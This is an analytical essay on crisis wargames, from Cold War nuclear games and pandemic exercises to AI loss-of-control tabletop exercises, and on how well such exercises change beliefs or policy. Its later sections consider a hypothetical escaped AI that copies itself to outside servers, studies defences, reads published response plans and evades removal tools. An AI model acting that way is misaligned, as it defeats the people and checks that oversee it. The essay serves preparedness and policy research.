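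The economist Thomas Schelling ran crisis games for officials in the early 1960s. His best-known argument for gaming is that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent may well think of some. Others at RAND were less convinced. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones debated the method in a series of internal papers in 1964, and Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

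The idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow may have come from this work. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces it to a RAND game in 1961. This is RAND's account of its own influence, and other people, including the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, were promoting a hotline at about the same time.

### Why players held back

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records to study why officials in wargames avoided nuclear weapons. He examined 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, and players used nuclear weapons in only 2 of them. During the games or in debriefs, players explained their restraint by citing fear of retaliation in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in 9, concern for reputation in 8, ethical objections in 3 and the danger of setting a precedent in 1.

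The senior players were also more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use students in place of officials, even though students did well in Green's forecasting experiments.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, praises Pauly's use of wargame records but finds about a quarter of his classifications debatable. In one game, for example, players saw no role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and also worried about escalation, but Pauly counted only the worry about escalation. A more basic problem is that Pauly's appendix describes most scenarios in a few words, so readers may not know whether a crisis led to fighting. If a crisis in Poland never led to fighting between the superpowers, it would be unsurprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon.

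Players in other games were less restrained. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes SCYLLA III-73, a game in which the US side used 54 nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion. The memo reporting the game to the defence secretary expressed optimism that limited nuclear use could send a signal and avoid a wider war. More recently, the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money discussed a US-China war game that ended in general nuclear war in 3 of 15 runs. Its designers were looking for conditions that make nuclear use more likely, and they left out ethics and wider politics, so its 20% rate is not comparable with Pauly's 2 in 26.

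### The Sigma games on Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon ran a series of games about the growing conflict in Vietnam. Each took almost 1,000 hours to design and run, and some players were among the most senior officials in Washington. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* records a four-day game in April 1964 with three teams of about 15 people, in which umpires decided the results by judgement.

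The US team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) finds much the same result throughout the series, despite changes in players, rules and scenarios. The war became long and costly, and public opinion at home limited what the United States could do. In the 1962 game, the opposing team said it aimed to win even if this took years, while the Americans seemed to be trying not to lose.

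Some players took the warning seriously. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior in 1964 why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent game had shown that they did not work. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, objected that the game gave too little weight to air power, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara objected that it gave too much to human emotion. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson, and the bombing campaign began in 1965.

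LeMay's point about method was reasonable, because the umpires decided how much bombing North Vietnam could endure, and a player who disagreed could not prove them wrong by playing better. But the belief that bombing would succeed was also an assumption, and the war tested it much more harshly. Officials could have used the disagreement to decide what to investigate next, such as how quickly North Vietnam could repair its supply routes.

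The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates when the bombing began and US Marines landed at Da Nang. These predictions are less impressive than they sound because many players worked on Vietnam policy and may have already known about the plans. The players' understanding of why bombing would fail was more useful than the correct dates.

### Proud Prophet

Schelling had wanted to run a large superpower crisis game under President Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. Schelling got his chance two decades later with Proud Prophet, a secret 1983 game that tested actual US and NATO war plans. In the U.S. Army War College's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, Frank Jones writes that several hundred people took part and that play ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's top military officer, General John Vessey,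 made the final decisions for the US side. They hid their involvement by using stand-ins, because they feared that players would behave differently if they knew and that a leak would alarm Moscow.

The game began with a biological attack on Bonn, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded West Germany. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited nuclear strike with artillery shells. The planners had assumed the Soviet side would stop and accept a ceasefire. Instead it responded with a similar strike, and both sides moved on to larger weapons. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. The game ended in a general nuclear war that killed half a billion people.

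This result need not contradict the restraint that Pauly found, because the games had different purposes. Many of Pauly's players were free to look for a way out of a crisis. Weinberger was testing a doctrine that prescribed escalation if conventional defence failed, and he followed it to the end. The result is good evidence that the plan lacked a reliable stopping point, but weaker evidence that Weinberger would have followed it in a real war.

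Paul Bracken, who observed the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey immediately discarded several strategies, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. Outsiders cannot easily check how much the game contributed to this, because the Pentagon released the after-action report without its findings or their real-world implications. The public account therefore relies heavily on participants' memories.

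### Did Able Archer bring war closer?

In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, a limited nuclear strike failed to halt a Soviet invasion, and NATO commanders launched further strikes on the morning of 11 November. Participants worked from command posts and did not move missiles. There is dispute over whether Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for preparations for a real attack.

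The case for serious danger rests mainly on a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board on intelligence. The board interviewed more than 75 people and concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". According to the National Security Archive (2025), US intelligence had picked up an alert in a Soviet air army that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, did not recommend a matching alert, and later asked what might have happened if US forces had begun one. NATO had also changed the exercise that year, using new message formats and moving its imaginary forces through several stages of alert instead of starting them at the highest.

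In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that no such crisis occurred. East German officials knew the exercise's script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet computer system for detecting a surprise attack was still in development. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to his attention. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but says they never approached the level required for war.

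Miles has the better evidence on what Soviet leaders believed, because much of his material comes from their side. That evidence does not rule out a more limited danger. A regional air force could have prepared for an attack without the Politburo's involvement, and an American counter-alert might then have given the leadership a real reason to worry. The US government had already kept President Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise, a sensible precaution that made it look less like cover for a war.

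The argument is also harder to settle because governments still control the records. In 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the State Department had deleted 15 pages about the episode, including Perroots's warning, from an official history it had already published.

### The origin of the "Day After" method

The "Day After" method dates from the early 1990s, when Roger Molander and colleagues at RAND were studying the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Players first dealt with a future crisis, then with the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Finally, they returned to the present and decided what the government should do to prepare. RAND later adapted this structure for its AI series.

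The return to the present addresses a weakness of the Sigma games, whose warnings did not lead to any agreed tasks. But a list of tasks still needs money, an owner and someone to check progress. In the pandemic exercises, one of these was often missing.

### Four exercises and one pandemic

The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and its partners held Dark Winter, a US exercise, in June 2001. Exercise Cygnus involved about 950 people from British government and emergency services over three days in October 2016. Crimson Contagion was a series of US government exercises between January and August 2019. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins organised Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, bringing together 15 leaders from business, government and public health in New York.

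| Exercise | Scenario | Gaps that players met | What happened in COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | Terrorists release smallpox in three US states | Too little vaccine and hospital space; unclear federal and state powers | Hospitals were overwhelmed, and states clashed with Washington over supplies and restrictions |
| Cygnus | A flu pandemic kills 200,000–400,000 people in Britain | Too little capacity in social care; poorly coordinated plans | More than 235,000 deaths by the end of 2023; heavy losses in care homes |
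| Crimson Contagion | Flu from China kills 586,000 Americans | Confusion over who was in charge; shortages of money and protective equipment | More than 1.1 million American deaths; states competed for masks and ventilators |
| Event 201 | A new coronavirus kills 65 million people in 18 months | Weak international coordination; false information | The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 |

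Both flu exercises exposed shortages that a coronavirus would also cause, so the organisers did not need to guess the exact disease to find important problems. In Cygnus, local officials doubted that care homes could take in the patients hospitals would need to discharge. Britain's National Audit Office reported that hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month in spring 2020, when testing was limited.

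### What governments did with the warnings

The report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it set out 22 detailed lessons. Evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry showed that the government had completed work on only eight of them when COVID-19 struck. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. However, civil servants had drafted emergency legislation after Cygnus, and this became a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

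The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, a larger problem that completing all 22 lessons would not have fixed. Britain's strategy assumed influenza and concentrated on coping with the disease once it had spread. Cygnus opened in the seventh week of an outbreak, so its players never had to decide whether to stop transmission through mass testing, border controls or a lockdown. Alice, a smaller British exercise held earlier in 2016, had a more relevant scenario. It involved a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment, but officials gave it much less attention.

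The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and a plan of action within six. The government had not published the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had already obtained it. If it had been published earlier, Parliament or the care sector might have asked what had happened to its recommendations. A virus could not exploit the report, so keeping it secret did at least as much to spare the government embarrassment as to protect the country from an enemy.

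Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of ignored advice, because it ended only about four months before the first known COVID-19 cases. No government could have rebuilt its supply of protective equipment in that time. But the confusion over leadership was much older. In January 2022, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the health department's handling of emergencies on its list of high-risk programmes, citing failings that had persisted for more than a decade. The United States has not held an independent national inquiry like Britain's, so it has no comparable public account of what officials did with each recommendation.

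Preparations went further after Dark Winter, and by the end of 2001 the US government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the main order, so the order cannot be credited to the exercise alone. The stockpile was useful against smallpox, the threat in the scenario, but it did not help patients with a new coronavirus.

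### A disputed number in Dark Winter

In Dark Winter, 3,000 people caught smallpox in the first attack, and the designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, the fourth generation of cases reaches 3 million (3,000 × 10³). Players saw this figure as a worst case if they failed to control the outbreak.

Researchers disputed the assumption almost immediately. Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a rate of three in a 2001 model. At that rate, the fourth generation has 81,000 cases (3,000 × 3³), about 37 times fewer. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated a rate of roughly four to six in *Nature* the same year.

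In 2002, organisers Tara O'Toole, Michael Mair and Thomas Inglesby explained that they had based their choice on past European outbreaks that began when travellers brought in smallpox. They gave most weight to outbreaks in winter, when smallpox spreads more easily, and in populations with little immunity. Their critics could reply that these outbreaks were unusually bad and that patients infect fewer people once doctors recognise the disease.

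At either rate, Dark Winter would have shown that the country had too little vaccine and that governors and federal officials might disagree about quarantine. The rate mattered much more to how urgent the problem seemed and how much money it deserved. Running the exercise at both rates would have shown which decisions depended on the rate. Even without a second run, the facilitator could have told players in the debrief that a lower rate was plausible and asked which of their orders they would withdraw.

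### Event 201 and the charge of foreknowledge

Event 201 simulated a coronavirus pandemic two months before the first reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan. Its designers had good reason to choose a coronavirus, since coronaviruses had already caused serious outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012. But their virus was deadlier than the real one, and they wrongly assumed that no vaccine could be ready within the first year. Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the real virus's genetic sequence.

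The similarity soon fed a conspiracy theory that the organisers had planned the pandemic or known it was coming. On 24 January 2020, Johns Hopkins stated that the exercise was not a prediction and that its death toll did not apply to the new outbreak. Online films and the Gates Foundation's role helped the theory spread anyway. The theory was especially awkward because the players had discussed how to counter false information in a pandemic.

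Something similar happened two years later. In 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, held an exercise about a fictional outbreak of monkeypox (now called mpox) that began in May 2022. A real outbreak drew worldwide attention that same month. Because there are many exercises on many diseases, an occasional close match is likely, but it looks suspicious to someone who hears only about that one exercise.

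Secrecy would not solve this problem, since a leaked exercise might look even worse. Organisers can publish the scenario and their reasons for choosing it before anything similar happens. Event 201's organisers streamed the session live and put the videos online. This did not stop the theory, but it let journalists check what the players had said.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Designers of nuclear and pandemic exercises had facts to work from. Nuclear planners knew roughly what their weapons could destroy and the doctrine of at least one side. Epidemiologists could use past smallpox outbreaks to debate Dark Winter's transmission rate. No similar record exists of uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world, so there were no past cases against which to check RAND's assumption about how far its agents would spread in a week.

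Unlike a mutating virus, an AI opponent can also study the defence and look for gaps in it. Human enemies can do this too, and Proud Prophet shows how badly experienced officials can misjudge them, even with years of intelligence about their plans. An AI might be even harder to predict, because players cannot assume that it shares human fears or knows only what a person could know.

Pauly's findings apply only partly to loss of control. His players held back mainly because they feared retaliation, and many also worried about their country's reputation. These motives could still restrain Washington and Beijing in a crisis caused by an escaped AI, but they might not restrain the AI, which may have no territory or reputation to lose. An exercise that gives the AI player a human leader's caution could make deterrence look more effective than it would be.

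The institutional lessons transfer much better. Confusion over who was in charge slowed players in both smallpox and flu scenarios, and officials can settle that question before an AI emergency without knowing the AI's goals. The British experience is a reason to test preparations that depend on a particular kind of AI against several scenarios. For example, a plan for agents that escape from a known company may fail if the agents run on a stolen model.

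Event 201's designers underestimated how quickly scientists could produce a vaccine. Designers of AI exercises could likewise underestimate how quickly defensive tools will improve, such as software that finds and removes copies of an escaped model. They could also be too optimistic about these tools, which, unlike a vaccine, would face an opponent that deliberately looks for ways around them.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for pandemics because an AI with internet access could read a published response plan. But complete secrecy would make it easy for officials to leave the work unfinished, as they did after Cygnus. A government could keep the technical details secret and still publish the number of recommendations, along with the department responsible and the deadline for each.

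Able Archer is relevant to any live rehearsal on real networks. If the United States practised disconnecting data centres and moving military systems to backup links, China might mistake this for preparation for a cyberattack. Notifying China in advance would reduce that risk, but an uncontrolled AI could learn of the rehearsal from the notice. In a routine drill, with no uncontrolled AI known to be at large, alarming another government is probably the more pressing risk.

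## Do exercises change minds or policy?

An exercise can teach people something, change how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, or lead an institution to act, but one of these effects does not guarantee the others. An official could learn from Robot Insurgency that the government has no way to selectively shut down compromised machines, yet be no more worried about rogue AI. Another official could leave very worried and change nothing at work. George Ball took the Sigma games seriously as a warning about bombing North Vietnam, but the United States went ahead with the bombing.

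### What players learn

The best evidence on learning comes from educational games on other subjects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Pieter Wouters and colleagues, 2013) found that players learned more than people taught by conventional methods, by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and remembered more on later tests, by 0.36. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average player did better than about 61% of the comparison group at first and 64% later. Games worked better when they were combined with other teaching, played over several sessions, and played in groups. AI crisis exercises are usually played in groups, but for only one session.

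Traci Sitzmann's 2011 meta-analysis of computer-based simulation games for training found that players retained 9% more than comparison groups, but learned less than people taught by other active methods. A crisis exercise might therefore teach more than a lecture but less than a good seminar in which officials argue over a draft response plan.

Such studies can score answers as right or wrong, which is harder to do in exercises on loss of control. An organiser can test whether players know who is allowed to order a data centre to disconnect, but not whether they correctly understand the aims of a future superintelligence.

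Some researchers have measured learning from games about present-day AI. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a party game about how image generators respond to prompts. Ten groups of three played six rounds of seven minutes each. Every player answered seven open questions before and after, and the researchers judged whether the answers showed accurate, flawed or no understanding. They call their results preliminary evidence of learning. The players also had a tutorial between the two surveys, which may account for some of the learning, and the second survey came at the end of the session, so it could not measure what players would remember months later.

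Evidence from games about AI competition is thinner. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) interviewed players after a large multi-team game about AI and planned a fuller evaluation. One player suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals. This could be a useful lesson about AI companies, or the player could have learned only how people behave when a game gives them goals and rewards. It is hard to tell which from an interview straight after play.

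### What players come to believe

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising have seen what look like large changes in players' beliefs about AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these observations impressions. For firmer evidence, they refer to a forthcoming study by Lara Mani and colleagues. CSER says it evaluates the game with surveys before and after play, observation during the session and facilitators' assessments, and that publications will follow. The Mani study does not appear to have been published as of December 2026, so there is no public figure for how many players change their minds, by how much or for how long.

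One of the game's stated aims is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. The surveys may show that players find these risks more plausible afterwards, which would meet that aim, but they will not show whether the new beliefs are more accurate. Someone who raises their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 20% has become more accurate only if the true risk is closer to 20% than to 5%, and nobody knows the true risk.

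The other evidence comes mostly from players' own accounts. Adler, for example, titled his article *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. But people are more likely to write about a game if it changed their views. Many players of Intelligence Rising also already worked on AI or its governance, so their reactions may differ from those of a sceptical minister.

Several campaigners left the Warsaw exercise on animal welfare convinced that they had less time than they had thought. Their conclusion depends heavily on the game's timetable, which the session could not test. In the game, US companies developed AGI after the second of four rounds. If AGI had arrived ten years later, a strike or a consumer campaign would have had longer to work.

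One participant found it striking that both versions of the game ended with the United States and China close to war. But the same organisation had adapted both versions from the *AI 2027* exercise, so the similar endings are weaker evidence than they would be from two unrelated games.

In the game, a donor to the animal movement tried to assassinate the US president. The day after the session, the political activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated. According to *AGI animals wargame*, events that had seemed extreme during the game felt less implausible afterwards. Kirk's assassination was a reason to take political violence seriously, but it had nothing to do with AI or animal farming and did not make the rest of the scenario more likely.

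Exercises can also affect people who did not play. One reader praised the organisers' "incredibly in-depth forecasting", although the organisers had called the forecast behind their starting scenario amateur.

### What institutions have done

The clearest policy result is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA announced in January 2025. The agency's director, Jen Easterly, said at the time that about 150 specialists who took part in two tabletop exercises had shaped it. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what the agency may do with that information.

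CISA had already planned to write the playbook when it held the first exercise, so the exercises probably influenced its contents more than the decision to produce it. They may have had a visible result because the agency already had a document to write and staff to write it, so a player's complaint that companies did not know whom to call could go directly into a draft. The playbook covers cybersecurity, though, so it is not evidence that an exercise can get a government to prepare for an AI that escapes human control.

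There appears to be no documented case of a loss-of-control exercise leading to a law, office or budget. Some influence may be secret or indirect. An official who played Robot Insurgency might ask for a contingency plan months later without mentioning the game. The *AI 2027* exercises helped shape a public forecast, and a politician who read it could be responding partly to decisions players made. But if nobody records these connections, outsiders cannot tell whether the exercise mattered or the official would have acted anyway.

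The European exercises on criminal misuse produced a list of priorities. Participants also saw the simulated crisis as an opportunity, because it brought attention, money and political will that governments could use for lasting preparations. Shamir and colleagues do not report that any of the three governments has adopted a measure as a result. Their findings came out only in July 2026, so it is too early to call the exercises a failure.

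Members of Congress left the Red Kraken game with ideas but no documented policy. In press coverage collected by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Michael McCaul questioned whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents to see how an opponent might respond to decisions. He also raised the idea of including cyber weapons in military sales or financing for other countries. If Congress later passes such a measure, a draft or statement by McCaul from before the game would help show whether he already had the idea.

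A policy change is especially hard to credit to an exercise when the organiser already wanted that result. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon for 14 senior cybersecurity executives, designed to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyberdefence. If the Army then buys more agents, the exercise may have helped it choose which ones, but the Army favoured adoption before the event.

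### The case against persuasive scenarios

Sean Lawson criticizes AI companies' "day after" planning on the grounds that people treat a frightening story as evidence of a threat. In his account, serious people imagine a disaster, journalists report that these people are worried, and their worry becomes another reason to believe in the disaster. In the story, Washington will act only after a catastrophe, unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. The company telling the story can then offer policies that suit its interests.

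Lawson compares this planning to company research that also works as marketing, with members of Congress as the audience. The executives Curi described were indeed trying to educate Congress before a disaster. Their motive is a reason to check their claims, but the claims may still be true. A company that knows its agents have escaped from internal tests may have good reason to worry as well as a commercial interest in the coming law.

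Lawson traces the pattern through thirty years of imagined cyber disasters, some in closed government exercises and others on live television or in films that promoted security companies. In a scenario from a RAND study published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the real war with Iran in 2026.

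This is a fair warning against reading an old scenario as a forecast, although one war is a small test. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm, since it may have led governments and companies to strengthen their defences. If the chance of a cyber catastrophe were 9.5% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years (0.905³⁰). Thirty years without one is strong evidence against repeated claims that disaster was almost certain within a year, but it can't show that the annual risk is negligible, particularly if AI is changing what attackers can do.

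Psychological research supports Lawson's concern about vivid stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations that year. The invasion gave the second group a cause they could picture, and their average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), even though a suspension after an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

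An AI exercise supplies many such causes over several hours. Players may forget that scripted events, such as rogue agents appearing in Robot Insurgency, are not evidence about the real risk. They can still reasonably change their minds if the discussion raises a good argument they had not considered, for example that the government could not disconnect infected machines even if it found them. They should then be able to defend their new estimate with that argument alone.

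News coverage can omit this distinction. Axios reported in 2025 that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition in AI. The alarm may be justified, but the game cannot validate it, because its designers made competition tempting. The game's own briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, encourage a similar reading. They describe the dynamics and decisions players will meet as "representative of the future" of AI development, though "possible in the future" would be more accurate.

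A scenario can also persuade people of something worthwhile. Lawson recalls that about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and that President Reagan credited it in his diary with helping to change his views. Many people would welcome a president becoming more careful with nuclear weapons, but the film provided no evidence about how likely a war was.

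### Why rehearse something unlikely?

Lawson accepts that governments and companies should make contingency plans for an uncertain future. Smith and colleagues give much the same reason for running exercises about AGI.

A rehearsal can be worthwhile even if an AI emergency is unlikely, because rehearsals are cheap. Suppose an emergency has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion. A rehearsal that reduced the damage by 1% would be worth $10 million a year (0.01 × 0.01 × $100 billion). If the emergency were ten times less likely, the rehearsal would be worth $1 million a year, still far more than the cost of two hours of a dozen officials' time.

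The odds matter much more for expensive measures. If the government could prevent the same emergency entirely by restricting data centres at a cost of $5 billion a year, the policy would pay for itself only if the annual chance of the emergency were above 5%. An exercise can show officials how to impose the restrictions and who would object, but they need other evidence to decide whether the risk is that high. So someone can accept the case for rehearsal and still reject a costly law that the organisers recommend.

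The argument that exercises expose gaps however likely the scenario is has a similar limit. A missing emergency contact is a real gap and easy to fix. But every institution has many gaps, and a vivid scenario draws attention to the ones it happens to include. Britain's preparations for influenza, for example, left it poorly prepared for a coronavirus. Before paying for a major fix, officials should ask whether it would also help in other emergencies, such as an ordinary cyberattack or a long power cut.

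Eligible Receiver, a 1997 US military exercise on Lawson's list, shows that organisers can get stronger evidence by testing real systems. It only simulated attacks on power and emergency telephone systems, but specialists from the National Security Agency actually broke into Defense Department networks. The break-ins showed that the networks were vulnerable, whereas the simulated attacks showed only what officials feared. In 1998, after the exercise and a series of real intrusions, the Pentagon set up a task force to defend its networks. An AI company could likewise hold a discussion about a runaway agent and separately test, in a secure copy of its systems, whether staff can revoke an agent's access.

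### How organisers can avoid misleading players

Organisers could give players a short list of assumptions at the start, including how quickly AI improves, what the AI can do and which events will happen whatever the players decide. They should also say whether they consider each assumption likely or chose it to make the session useful. The Intelligence Rising team explained the game's unusually fast technological progress in the debrief. Telling players beforehand as well would let them keep it in mind while they play, and would reduce the suspense only slightly.

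In some runs of an exercise, the suspicious signal should have a harmless explanation. For example, a company might detect what looks like an AI copying itself to outside servers, then discover that an engineer had started an unannounced backup. If every suspicious signal in training turns out to be a rogue AI, players may learn to order a shutdown too readily. If only one in 100 such signals in real life is an escape, officials who always disconnect a data centre will do so unnecessarily 99 times for each escape they stop. Players should not know in advance which version they are in, and the harmless version should sometimes continue into the second turn so that they have to deal with the consequences of a false alarm.

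The debrief should separate what the organisers decided from what the players decided. For Robot Insurgency, a one-page summary could look like this:

| What happened | Who decided it | What players can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents carried out the attack | RAND, in the script | Nothing about how likely such an attack is |
| The agents spread worldwide within a week | RAND, in the script | They should ask specialists whether this is technically possible |
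| The group wanted China's help | The players, after an expert identified the attacker | They might want the same in reality if they were equally certain |
| Nobody knew which machines to switch off | The players, using their own knowledge | They should check whether an agency has this information |

Measuring whether an exercise changes beliefs requires a comparison group and a later survey. An organiser with 100 volunteers could randomly assign half to play now and half to play six months later. Everyone would estimate the same risks at the start and again just before the second group played, when the first group would have had six months to reconsider. If individual estimates typically varied by 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 8 points. It would be larger if players in the same session influenced each other, as they probably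 would. The survey should also ask for reasons, to distinguish players who cite a new argument from those who only remember a frightening ending.

The organisers could ask the players' institutions at the same time what happened to each gap. They would record who took responsibility for it, what that person did, and whether the work had been planned before the exercise. RAND has run hundreds of sessions, so even a brief questionnaire to past players could produce the first systematic record of what these exercises change.
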